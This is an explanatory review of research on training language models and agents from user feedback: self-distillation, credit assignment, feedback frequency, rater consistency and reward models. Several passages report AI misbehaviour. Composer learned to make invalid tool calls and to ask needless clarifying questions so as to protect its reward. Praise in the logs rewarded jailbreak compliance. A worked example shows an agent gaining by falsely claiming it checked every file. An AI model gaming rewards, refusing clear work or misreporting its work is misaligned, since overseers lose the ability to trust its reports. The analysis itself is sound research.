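*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) presents a method that needs neither a reward model nor a rewritten answer. It builds on the observation that a model can often fix its answer after reading a complaint, so the same model should be able to tell which parts of the old answer the complaint applies to.

Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's answer and o the user's next message. After the user replies, the training software gives the model x again, but this time it adds o, labelled as a future message from the user that should guide the answer. The model doesn't write a new answer. The software looks up the probability that the model now gives to each token in the old answer, and compares it with the probability the model gave without the reply:

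A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

Here y_i is the token at position i and y_<i stands for the tokens before it. A_i is the token's advantage, which in reinforcement learning measures how much better or worse a choice was than expected. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

In the paper's example, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model answers "YES, water is wet," and the user complains that they asked for only YES or NO. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

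| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "YES" | 0.60 | 0.75 | log(0.75 / 0.60) = +0.22 |
| A filler word | 0.40 | 0.02 | log(0.02 / 0.40) = −3.0 |

Training would make "YES" slightly more likely and the filler word much less likely. A thumbs-down on the whole answer would also have penalized "YES", even though it was the only word the user wanted.

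Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, on average, these updates move the model's ordinary predictions towards the ones it makes after reading the reply. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's predictions. In self-distillation, the student and the teacher are the same model, but only the teacher has seen the reply.

If the user's reply has nothing to do with the model's answer, the two sets of probabilities are nearly the same and the model learns almost nothing. The researchers show this with a user who asks for an email and then asks "What is 27*4?" When the user instead asks for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get strongly negative advantages. The method therefore doesn't need a separate classifier to decide whether a message is feedback.

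### What the experiment found

The team trained four models on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat that other researchers had selected because users expressed dissatisfaction or asked for changes. These conversations contained around 50,000 pairs of an answer and a follow-up. The table gives the scores of the two Qwen models before and after training. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

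| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 37.9 → 46.1 |
| IFEval | 83.9 → 85.0 | 81.9 → 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 14.0 → 15.5 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 → 16.2 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 62.5 → 63.3 | 58.1 → 58.0 |

The smaller Qwen model improved most on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on the hard maths and coding prompts. Two versions of Olmo 3, an open model, mostly gained less than two points per test. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when the model is already good at interpreting a follow-up, because it acts as its own teacher.

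In this experiment too, the users had been replying to other models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The gains didn't come from imitating those models, since training Qwen3-4B to copy the logged answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on an unfiltered WildChat sample of the same size, the AlpacaEval gain shrank from 2.6 points to 1.4, and the score on hard prompts fell by 0.6. Unfiltered conversations therefore seem to harm self-distillation less than RLHI, although the two experiments used different models and tests.

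The same method can adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly answers, the trained model beat its original version more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. When the simulated user's preferences were reversed, the model adapted to the new preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues caution that someone could also use the method to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, because the method can't distinguish a fair correction from a malicious one.

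Self-distillation teaches the model to act as if it had seen the user's reply, even when it hasn't. This is harmless for the YES-or-NO user, whose instruction was already in the prompt. But "Keep the ones under dispute" adds a condition that wasn't in the original request. After training on it, the model may keep disputed files when other people ask it to delete old ones, whether or not they want that.

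### When does hindsight match what the user wants?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that the method pursues the user's hidden reward, meaning how much the user really values an answer. They describe its assumptions as clearly idealised:

- The user picks each reply with a probability that depends on how common it is and how much reward it brings: p(o | x, y) ∝ p(o | x) × exp(r(x, y, o)).
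- After reading the reply, the model updates as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would: π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) × p(o | x, y).
- The value of an answer, r(x, y), is the average of r(x, y, o) over the replies the user might send.

By Bayes' rule, the advantage of a whole answer is then log p(o | x, y) − log p(o | x), which measures how much likelier the reply is after this answer than in general. Substituting the rule for how users reply and averaging over replies gives

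average advantage = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where Z(x, y) is the factor that makes the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one. Raising the advantage therefore raises the hidden reward, as long as Z stays about the same from one answer to another.

However, Z can vary. Suppose one answer would bring the user a reward of 5 and another a reward of 1, whatever the user said next. Log Z is then 5 for the better answer and 1 for the worse one, so both have an advantage of zero. The user's replies would be the same after either answer, so a method that learns only from replies can't tell which answer was better. For example, it can't learn which reports were good from an office manager who types "ok" after good and bad reports alike.

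### Which step does a complaint refer to?

A complaint to a chatbot usually concerns the single message before it. An agent may have taken hundreds of steps since the person last wrote, so it can be harder to tell which step a complaint is about. Complaints in Baumann and colleagues' coding sessions varied in how clearly they identified the mistake. One user identified it directly, noting that the agent had overlooked an available data field. Another sent a screenshot of a feature that still didn't work after the agent had reported fixing it, which showed the result but not the cause. A third had asked for a change to a README file, but the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word, so only the timing of the interruption indicated what was wrong.

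In the office, suppose the agent decides at step 3 to measure a file's age from the day it was opened. At step 212 it deletes a contract that someone edited last month, and at step 400 it reports success. The manager complains about the contract. Penalising only the final report would leave the bad rule from step 3 in place, while penalising all 400 steps equally would discourage hundreds of sensible ones. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, spreads credit equally across the steps when it is rewarded only for the final outcome.

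*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ties each user reaction to everything the agent did since the user's previous message. Confirming something or supplying a requested detail counts as +1, a challenge or a request for clarification as −1, and a vague reply as 0. The software compares each value with reactions at the same point in other attempts at the task. It then adds the result to the credit for the final outcome, at no more than half weight, so that success at the task remains the main goal.

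Compared with training on outcomes alone, this raised average success across nine customer-service tests from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Most of the gain came from telecom support, where the larger model's success rate rose from 26.3% to 83.6% on one test. On some retail tests, success fell. The smaller model's gain disappeared when the researchers moved each reaction one turn out of place or randomised whether it counted as positive or negative, which suggests that the gain depended on matching reactions to recent actions.

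The users were simulated, though, and each secretly labelled its own messages as a challenge, a confirmation and so on, which real people don't do. The scheme also counts a user's change of mind as −1, even though the agent may have done nothing wrong. It would also miss the office mistake if the manager had written several messages between step 3 and the complaint.

*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Huawei that works backwards from a complaint. It collects earlier steps that share words, numbers or files with the complaint. A language model then labels each step, for example as the origin of the error, a step that passed it on, the place where it became visible, or an error the agent later repaired. The model can also propose a missing action, such as a check the agent never made. The system links the steps into a graph, suggests small hypothetical repairs,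 and uses a model to predict which repair would have prevented the complaint. It never reruns the job, which is an advantage when the job involved deleting files.

On two sets of failed runs, SIRCA was 36.6% and 13.5% more accurate, in relative terms, than the best alternative at locating the original error. A relative gain of 36.6% would raise accuracy from 20% to about 27%, for example, so the system could still miss the right step most of the time. These two sets had no real user complaints, so SIRCA used messages generated from the failure records. A third set, from telecom network work, had real complaints, and a run could have several causes. SIRCA found 32.5% more of those causes than the strongest alternative.

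*My FAULT* (2026) addresses a related problem by training an agent to diagnose its own failures and penalising the steps it blames. In 82 of 300 failed runs (27%), the most heavily penalised step was the one a separate language model judged decisive. That was well above chance, but the figure only measures agreement between two models.

*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) points out that in long projects, a follow-up message can revise earlier work and later changes can overwrite parts of it. Code that disappears from the final version may still have been correct when the agent wrote it.

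### Agents that learn from their users

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on interactions with real users. The company collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts users' responses into rewards, though the rewards preserve very little of any particular sentence. It then updates the weights and tests the result for regressions, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the updated Composer 1.5 produced 2.28% more edits that stayed in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

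Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated rewards. The second problem matters to anyone who relies on an agent's questions, because an agent trained this way might ask them to protect its score even when the request is clear.

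OpenClaw-RL, Wang and colleagues' system, keeps more of what the user wrote. A judging model reads each user reply and votes on whether the agent's last turn was good, bad or neutral. If the reply contains a usable correction, the judge condenses it into a short hint. The agent's model with the hint then teaches the same model without it, much as in self-distillation. Poor hints made training unstable, so the system picks from several hints the one that keeps the model's predictions closest to what it was already likely to write. It also limits how far the probability of any single token can move.

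The researchers simulated a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, each with a preferred writing style, such as homework that didn't look AI-written. When all three shared one model, it learned their preferences in an average of 10.3 sessions with both votes and hints. It took 14.1 sessions with votes alone and 29.7 with hints alone, because many replies contain no hint. Memory tools, which store preferences as text, took about 14.5 to 15 sessions. When each user had a separate model, training took about as long as memory (15.0 sessions against 15.1). The tests covered only writing style on school maths problems, so they don't show whether a complaint can teach an agent not to delete the wrong files.

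### Correcting one stretch of a long run

When developers know which step went wrong, they can restrict the training to it. This helps in long runs, where one bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes inserting a short hint at the faulty turn, such as a reminder of the available tools, and using the model's predictions with the hint to correct only that turn. Cursor's training team creates these hints, but in principle a user's complaint could serve as one once someone had traced it to a turn.

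A hint may still fail if it asks for something the model never does. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (Hao, Yang et al., 2026) tested self-distillation on maths problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts. A teacher with helpful context could solve many of them, but rescoring the student's own attempts taught the student very little, because it never reached the later parts of the right solution and so the teacher never scored them. Similarly, rescoring with the hint "keep the ones under dispute" could make the office agent less likely to delete a disputed file, but if the agent has never looked up a list of disputes, there is no such step to reinforce.

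Hao and colleagues keep the student's run up to the mistake, have the teacher write a short replacement for the faulty part, and train the student only on that replacement. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, this raised success from 18.0% to 52.4%, while ordinary rescoring of the student's runs reached 23.4%. Choosing the point of correction at random gave worse results, as did letting the teacher rewrite everything after the mistake. The feedback came from the simulated shop and other task environments, not from human complaints.

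Rewriting an agent's run is harder than rewriting a chatbot's answer, because changing an action changes what the tools return afterwards. In *Sleep-Time Training* (2026), an auxiliary model corrects the sequence of actions, then the software resets the environment and executes the new sequence to get real tool results. Only runs that pass a set of checks become training examples. For the office job, replaying the run would require a copy of the folder as it was before the first deletion.

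Even a perfect method for training on people's words would learn only from the errors they mention. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analyses 20,574 coding sessions, notes that developers fix some small mistakes themselves without telling the agent, so these fixes never appear in the logs as corrections. A training system could then treat the faulty code as acceptable.

Developers can also use corrections without changing the model's weights. *TellOnce* (2026) turns a user's corrections into written rules, each with a stated scope and a test for whether the agent has followed it. In experiments with simulated users, agents that only had the rules in their context complied 55.0% of the time, compared with 70.1% for agents that also ran the tests during the job. This approach suits a rule that applies only to one office's files, and only until the disputes are settled.

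## How informative and consistent is the feedback people give?

The training methods above assume that people comment on an agent's work, that their comments contain something usable, and that they would make similar comments on the same work a week later. Researchers have tested all three assumptions, mostly on chatbot logs because those are public. Their estimates of how often people comment range from 4% to 99%.

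### Why the counts differ so much

The lowest figure comes from Sharma and colleagues, who report feedback in 3.89% of WildChat conversations. They attribute the count to the data set introduced in *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), but that paper gives a share of 12.8%. *WildFeedback* leaves out conversations with only one user message, which make up most of WildChat and can't contain feedback because the user never responds to an answer.

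For *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024), one author read 223 conversations and found feedback in 77 of them (35%). The conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 models, and the sample excluded conversations with only one message.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the user messages after the first in 109 conversations and found feedback in well over half of those messages.

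| User message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Much of the gap between 4% and 99% comes from using different denominators. Suppose 85 of 100 conversations end after one answer, ten have a single follow-up without feedback, and five have six follow-ups each, with feedback in four of the six. Feedback then appears in 5% of all conversations, 33% of those with a follow-up, and 50% of the follow-ups.

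The choice of conversations also raised the count. Liu and colleagues took their LMSYS conversations from those in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. They picked the WildChat conversations at random, but picked only 34, and a few long ones supplied most of the late messages. Conversations often become long because the first answers weren't right.

Their definition is also broad. It counts "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback, even though the user may have liked the plot so far. Peng and colleagues looked for explicit satisfaction or dissatisfaction and found it in only about 18% of WildChat follow-ups.

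Models used to label feedback miss much of it. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini whole conversations, it found 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback, and 27% with an earlier prompt. In a sample that Shi and colleagues had experts label too, GPT-4 found 48% of the dissatisfied messages. Their published accuracy figures imply that the experts labelled about 30% of the sample as dissatisfied, and GPT-4 about 17%.

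An automatic count of feedback can also be right by accident. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' sample, people found 101 pieces of feedback and the model found 134, but only 58 of the model's were correct, though some of the other 76 were debatable. The same method flagged 34% of 334,319 conversations, almost exactly the share the human reader had found. A model trained on those examples would therefore see roughly the right amount of feedback, but much of it would be misidentified.

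Most people who use a chatbot never comment on its answer, while those who keep working with it often correct or refine its answers. The second group is more relevant to agents, since a long task usually involves several messages. In Baumann and colleagues' coding sessions, for instance, users pushed back after nearly half of all turns.

### What the comments contain

Don-Yehiya and colleagues sorted their 101 cases into five types. In 37 the user repeated or rephrased the request, and in 24 they asked for something the answer had left out. In 18 they pointed out an error and how to fix it, and in 13 they pointed out an error without saying how to fix it. The other nine were praise. Comments that say how to fix an error, such as "No, keep the ones under dispute", are the most useful kind, but they made up less than a fifth of the total.

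Praise was even rarer in the automatically labelled data, which had about 15 negative comments for each positive one. The researchers think this is natural, because users get a better answer by making a correction but gain nothing by saying thank you. As a result, developers have many examples of what people dislike and few of what they like, and they can't tell whether users who say nothing are satisfied or have given up.

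Praise can be a misleading signal. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read these requests, they saw that users tended to praise a model for going along with something improper. Many of the LMSYS cases were jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, in which the user encouraged the model as it complied. A system that treats all praise as reward would learn to comply sooner. Complaints were less distorted in this respect, because the models had refused in under 3% of cases, whether or not the user complained.

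Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most models in the logs, write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints. It was given only the original request in one version, and also the old answer and the complaint in the other. For comparison, it also answered randomly chosen requests. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set of about 20,000 answers. The table shows results for WildChat requests. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users.

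| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Complained-about requests, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Complained-about requests, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best scores on the short questions but the worst of the three trained versions on the longer ones, where Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. The pattern was the same with LMSYS requests, except that Mistral did best on MT-Bench after training on random requests.

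One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned from the complaints to guess at unstated wishes may stray from its instructions. Results from a reward model are consistent with this. When given only the original WildChat request, the reward model scored the answer written using the complaint higher than the one written without it just 9% of the time. When given the complaint as well, it did so 44% of the time. An answer that fits the complaint can be a poor answer to the request, which is all the trained model will be given.

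Training that ignored the content of the feedback did no better. KTO, a method that makes praised answers more likely and answers that drew complaints less likely, lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to between 21.3 and 24.3.

Shi and colleagues report more success, but most of their gain seems to come from GPT-4. They had GPT-4 summarise what each dissatisfied user wanted and write a better answer to match. Training on this data raised the win rate of Phi 3, a small model, from 15.4% to 32.4% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems. Training it instead on GPT-4's answers to ordinary prompts, with no users involved, raised the win rate to 30.5%. Most of the gain in Jin and colleagues' experiment also came from something other than users' comments.

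### Why people say so little

To find out why feedback is so uninformative, Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used chatbots for complex work such as coding, research and writing. Ten complained that the system lost track of the goal in long conversations. People usually repeated or reworded the request, which one person said they did "out of sheer laziness". If that failed, they started a new chat, tried another model or finished the job themselves. The five inexperienced users mostly gave up, and several hadn't known they could give feedback.

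The researchers analysed the interviews using the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation expect each other to be relevant, truthful, clear and as informative as necessary. They found four barriers, each with a failure on both sides.

| Barrier | What the system does | How the person responds |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Drifts away from the goal | Restarts the chat or gives up |
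| Verifiability | Makes claims that are hard to check | Skips the check and accepts the result |
| Communication | Doesn't ask when a request is unclear | Can't put the problem into words |
| Informativeness | Leaves things out, or does more than asked | Writes "try again" |

These failures reinforce each other. A vague comment gives the system little information, so the next answer is no better, and the person concludes that commenting is a waste of effort. One interviewee would stop trying a task after learning that it took seven prompts to get a good result.

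Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, which keeps the same underlying model but adds tools to the chat window meant to reduce these barriers. People can highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a step, or compare two versions side by side. If they can't say what is wrong, they can open a "huddle", a side panel in which the model asks short questions until the complaint is specific. Other tools suggest improvements to a comment before the person sends it, or explain how the model used the last one.

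Twenty people used both FeedbackGPT and ordinary ChatGPT for at least 20 minutes each, on writing tasks such as a fellowship application. On average, 58.4% of a person's comments referred to the goal with FeedbackGPT, compared with 32.5% with ChatGPT, and 90.6% said what to change, compared with 65.9%. More comments were also clearly worded (84.9% compared with 77.6%), but that difference could be due to chance. Even with FeedbackGPT, people wrote comments like "Need one more version".

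Comments also grew from 242 characters to 585 on average. Some of the increase may come from highlighted passages, which FeedbackGPT adds to the message it sends. The longer comments had no obvious benefit. Participants rated their productivity at 3.65 out of 5 with FeedbackGPT and 3.63 with ChatGPT, and the quality of the output at 3.91 and 3.87. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them.

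The study was small, its participants came mainly from technology companies and universities, and it covered only writing. Highlighting works well for writing because the whole product is on the screen. The equivalent for the office agent would be a comment attached to one deletion in the trace, which helps only if the manager opens the trace and recognises the file. FeedbackGPT gave people better ways to object, but they still had to notice that something was wrong, and verifiability was by far the most common barrier in the test, appearing in about half of the model's responses with either system.

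### Do two people give the same verdict?

Even detailed feedback is a poor guide if another person would give the opposite feedback. How often two people agree can overstate how consistent their judgments are. Suppose two reviewers each approve a random 90% of an office agent's deletions without reading anything. Both approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the deletions and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%.

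Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each label. For the two careless reviewers, κ = (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0. If they read the files and each still approves 90% of them, but they now agree on 95%, κ is 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, notes that kappa can also be misleading when one label is rare. If two reviewers each flag two different runs out of 100, they agree on 96% of the runs, but kappa is slightly below zero. It is safest to look at both percentage agreement and kappa.

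People often disagree about which of two answers is better. In *TaP* (2025), agreement on 300 pairs of answers was close to 80%, with ties allowed. Shi and colleagues' annotators agreed 63% of the time (κ = 0.44), even with a checklist of what the original user had wanted. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), annotators comparing AI-generated research ideas chose the same option in only 44% of cases, but they picked opposite sides in just 10%. In the rest, one called a tie and the other had a preference, which is a much milder disagreement.

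Agreement can also be very high. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 model answers, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.967. Such a high correlation is easier to reach when some of the answers are plainly bad.

Even deciding whether a message counts as feedback involves judgement. Shi and colleagues' experts agreed on satisfaction with a kappa of 0.70 but on dissatisfaction with a kappa of only 0.54, and Liu and colleagues reached 0.60 when naming the type of feedback.

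People agree more about agents when the question is whether a run succeeded. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students judged whether agents operating a computer had fully completed their tasks. Two of them agreed on 89.2% to 98.6% of runs, depending on the agent (κ = 0.77 to 0.88). Two annotators for *Hippo* (2026) agreed on 195 of 200 web-browsing traces (κ = 0.95). For coding agents, *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 on questions such as where an error began. Its annotators started from the same draft labels, written by Claude Opus 4.6, so some of their agreement may come from those drafts.

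Agreement is lower when people grade how well an agent worked. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), three people graded 117 traces on six aspects of the agent's goals, plans and actions. They agreed about 70% of the time on one half of the data and 67% on the other. In *Counsel* (2026), people who assessed written critiques of agents' runs agreed more, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.78. This measure is similar to kappa but works for any number of raters.

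These annotators had instructions, and often a list of criteria and the full trace, whereas the office manager has only a final report and a few minutes. Two managers who had the list of disputes would probably agree on whether the agent kept the right files, but they would be much less likely to agree on whether it left the folder tidy.

### Does one person give the same verdict twice?

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to their own past questions. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten of the people judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance, when they had called it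 slightly better.

This inconsistency limits how accurate any reward model can be. Suppose a person has a favourite in every pair but picks it only 80% of the time. If shown the same pair twice, they would make the same choice both times in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, which is the observed rate. A reward model that always predicted the favourite would still be wrong about one choice in five.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some of these answers don't express a preference. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people answered the same political question almost at random from one interview to the next. Such people have no settled opinion but answer anyway, to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Others form a preference on the spot, and the wording or order of the questions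 can change it. Others have stable preferences but about different things, since one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting.

In two public data sets of people's ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency skewed the ratings in one direction instead of cancelling out. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The result therefore depends substantially on which raters are kept, but the filtered verdict isn't necessarily right, because the less consistent raters may also have held different views.

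As the researchers say, the argument is strongest for questions of value. When one answer is clearly better, they expect most people to have a real and stable preference. For example, a manager who sees that the agent deleted a disputed file is unlikely to feel differently about it a few days later.

### What a reward model makes of a split

Suppose that 60 of 100 office managers always prefer a short final report, and the other 40 always prefer one that lists every deleted file. A reward model based on the Bradley-Terry formula looks for the gap in scores that reproduces the 60/40 split:

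gap = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

Neither group has a preference that weak. Describing the first group accurately would take a very large gap in favour of short reports, and describing the second would take an equally large gap in the other direction. The same 0.41 would also result if all 100 managers were close to indifferent and chose the short report 60% of the time, so nobody can tell these two offices apart from the score alone.

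Training on the score then makes the split more lopsided. If a model starts out equally likely to write either report and is trained with the usual penalty for drifting from its original behaviour, its odds of writing a short report at the optimum are e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The model writes short reports 60% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.1. At the lower value, 40 managers almost never get the list they wanted.

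Following the majority's preference took away the 40 managers' means of oversight, because they use the list to check for mistakes, whereas it would hardly matter if the choice were between two fonts.

### Praise that depends on what came before

A person can also reverse their judgement without being inconsistent. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking on green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. After every step, the participant gave feedback on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−50) to praise and treats (+50).

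The researchers scripted each dog to make two runs at its starting level (bad, alright or good) and then take the "alright" route on the third run, a detour that avoided the green squares. All participants therefore judged the same first step. The median score was +24 from people whose dog had been bad, −23.5 from those whose dog had been alright, and −18 from those whose dog had been good.

MacGlashan and colleagues describe this kind of feedback with the advantage function:

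A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the value of taking action a in situation s and then carrying on as usual, and V is the value of carrying on as usual. Suppose walking over the green is worth 1, the detour 2 and the best route 3. For a dog that always walks over the green, V is 1 and the detour earns 2 − 1 = +1. For a dog that has learned the best route, V is 3 and the same detour earns 2 − 3 = −1. Under the formula, a dog that already takes the detour should get zero for it, but participants gave that dog their harshest scores, so the formula fits people only roughly.

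The formula also explains why praise fades as the learner adopts a good action. V rises to meet Q, so the advantage shrinks to zero, and the trainer still approves but no longer sees a reason to say so. Knox and Stone's TAMER framework, which treats feedback as a fixed reward, can wrongly lower its estimate of an action when praise fades. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to teach a robot to stay still near a ball, giving it many quick rewards. When they later gave it a single reward for staying still, it moved away, because that reward was less than the earlier total and TAMER lowered its estimate of the action.

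Their own algorithm, COACH, uses feedback directly as the advantage, so any praise makes an action more likely. One of the researchers used it to teach the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) later proved that a version of the method settles on a stable behaviour if people's feedback equals the advantage. But to give such feedback, a trainer has to know how the learner currently behaves, which they can only estimate by watching.

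Each comment also has to be matched to the behavior it refers to. COACH assigned each comment to what the robot had been doing 0.2 seconds earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which adapted COACH, needed a delay of about one second for its task and trainers. A manager may wait hours before commenting on an agent's work.

In the office, the manager might praise the first report that lists deleted files, because earlier reports listed nothing. By December they expect a reason for each deletion and complain about the same list. Someone's idea of a correct result can even shift within a single task. If developers pool these reactions, they train a reward model on the same report labeled once as a success and once as a failure. Satisfaction labels taken from follow-up messages, as in WILDREWARD, are especially prone to this inconsistency. Side-by-side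 choices between two reports are less prone to it, because the manager compares the reports with each other instead of with last month's.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to drop unreliable judgements. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained only on clear preferences, which left 291 pairs from 821 judgements. The remaining data are more consistent but exclude the close comparisons, where a model most needs guidance.

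Developers can instead test consistency while they collect the data, by repeating questions, rewording them and swapping the order of the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend doing this and giving less weight to unstable answers. Every repeated question takes time that could have gone to a new one. Repeating questions also won't reveal that someone always takes "helpful" to mean comforting, because that person's answers will be consistent.

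Some reward models keep the disagreement, either by predicting a range of scores or by learning a separate score for each person or group. Either method could preserve the 60/40 split over final reports. Personal models need enough feedback from each person, which is scarce, and they will learn noise from someone who has no stable preference. If both kinds of manager share one agent, somebody still has to decide which report it writes.

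Written criteria seem to help people agree, judging by the high kappas for completed agent runs. But a list of criteria covers only what its author thought of, and few people would have included "spares files under dispute" before the first complaint. Researchers can also use criteria to override users deliberately. When Shi and colleagues had models write improved answers, they added the instruction that "the response should be safe", because some users had asked for harmful content.

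COACH interprets feedback relative to the learner's current behaviour, which explains why people can praise an action at first and criticise it later. It also means that old feedback goes out of date as the learner changes. A score of +24 for the detour meant that it was better than walking over the green. If a developer replayed that score to a dog that had since learned the shortest route, the dog would be taught to take the detour again. Years of logged conversations with older models have the same problem.

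In a single office, an easier option may be for the agent to keep a written note of the manager's reactions. It can then see that December's complaint conflicts with the earlier praise and ask which one still applies, though this interrupts the manager one more time.

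## What does a model learn when it is trained on people's approval?

Even consistent feedback can train an agent badly, because people judge only what they can see. An office manager who never opens the folder will approve an agent's report that says "I checked every file" whether or not it is true. Training makes approved behaviour more likely, so it can reinforce a false report as easily as a true one.

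Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three rewards in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Developers want the model to be correct, as judged by experts with unlimited time, but they can collect only the judgments of people with limited time. They usually train on an approximation of those judgments, such as a reward model, which reproduces people's mistakes.

### When a false claim pays

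Suppose the agent has checked 370 of the 400 files when it runs out of steps. It can admit that it didn't finish or claim that it checked everything. The manager approves an honest admission 60% of the time and a false claim 90% of the time, unless they catch it. The agent gets a reward of 1 for approval and 0 for anything else.

If k is the chance that the manager catches the false claim, the claim earns 0.9 × (1 − k) on average. It breaks even with honesty when

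0.9 × (1 − k) = 0.6, so k = 1/3

Training favours false claims if the manager catches fewer than a third of them. A penalty of P for each caught claim lowers this threshold to (0.9 − 0.6) / (0.9 + P). The table shows how the threshold depends on the penalty and on how people respond to an admission.

| Approval of honest admissions | Break-even rate if a caught claim earns 0 | Break-even rate if it earns −1 |
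|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67% | 32% |
| 60% | 33% | 16% |
| 80% | 11% | 5% |

The testers in Anthropic's permission study refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Spotting a false report is a different task, but if people caught false reports at that rate, the false claim would earn 0.78, compared with 0.60 for honesty. Even with the penalty of −1, the false claim would still earn slightly more, at 0.64.

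The manager also has to catch the false claim before the training system records the reward, because discovering a month later that nobody checked 30 files doesn't change the original thumbs-up. A true report of finished work also earns 0.9, with no risk of being caught, so an agent that can finish the job has a reason to do so, at least if the extra work doesn't reduce its reward. False claims increase an agent's reward most when it can't finish the job.

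The model words its reports in various ways, and training makes the wordings people approve of more common. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that k may fall as training goes on. Tired overseers quickly approve summaries that read well. A system trained on those approvals produces more confident, skimmable summaries, which then get even less scrutiny. The paper doesn't measure whether this loop happens in practice.

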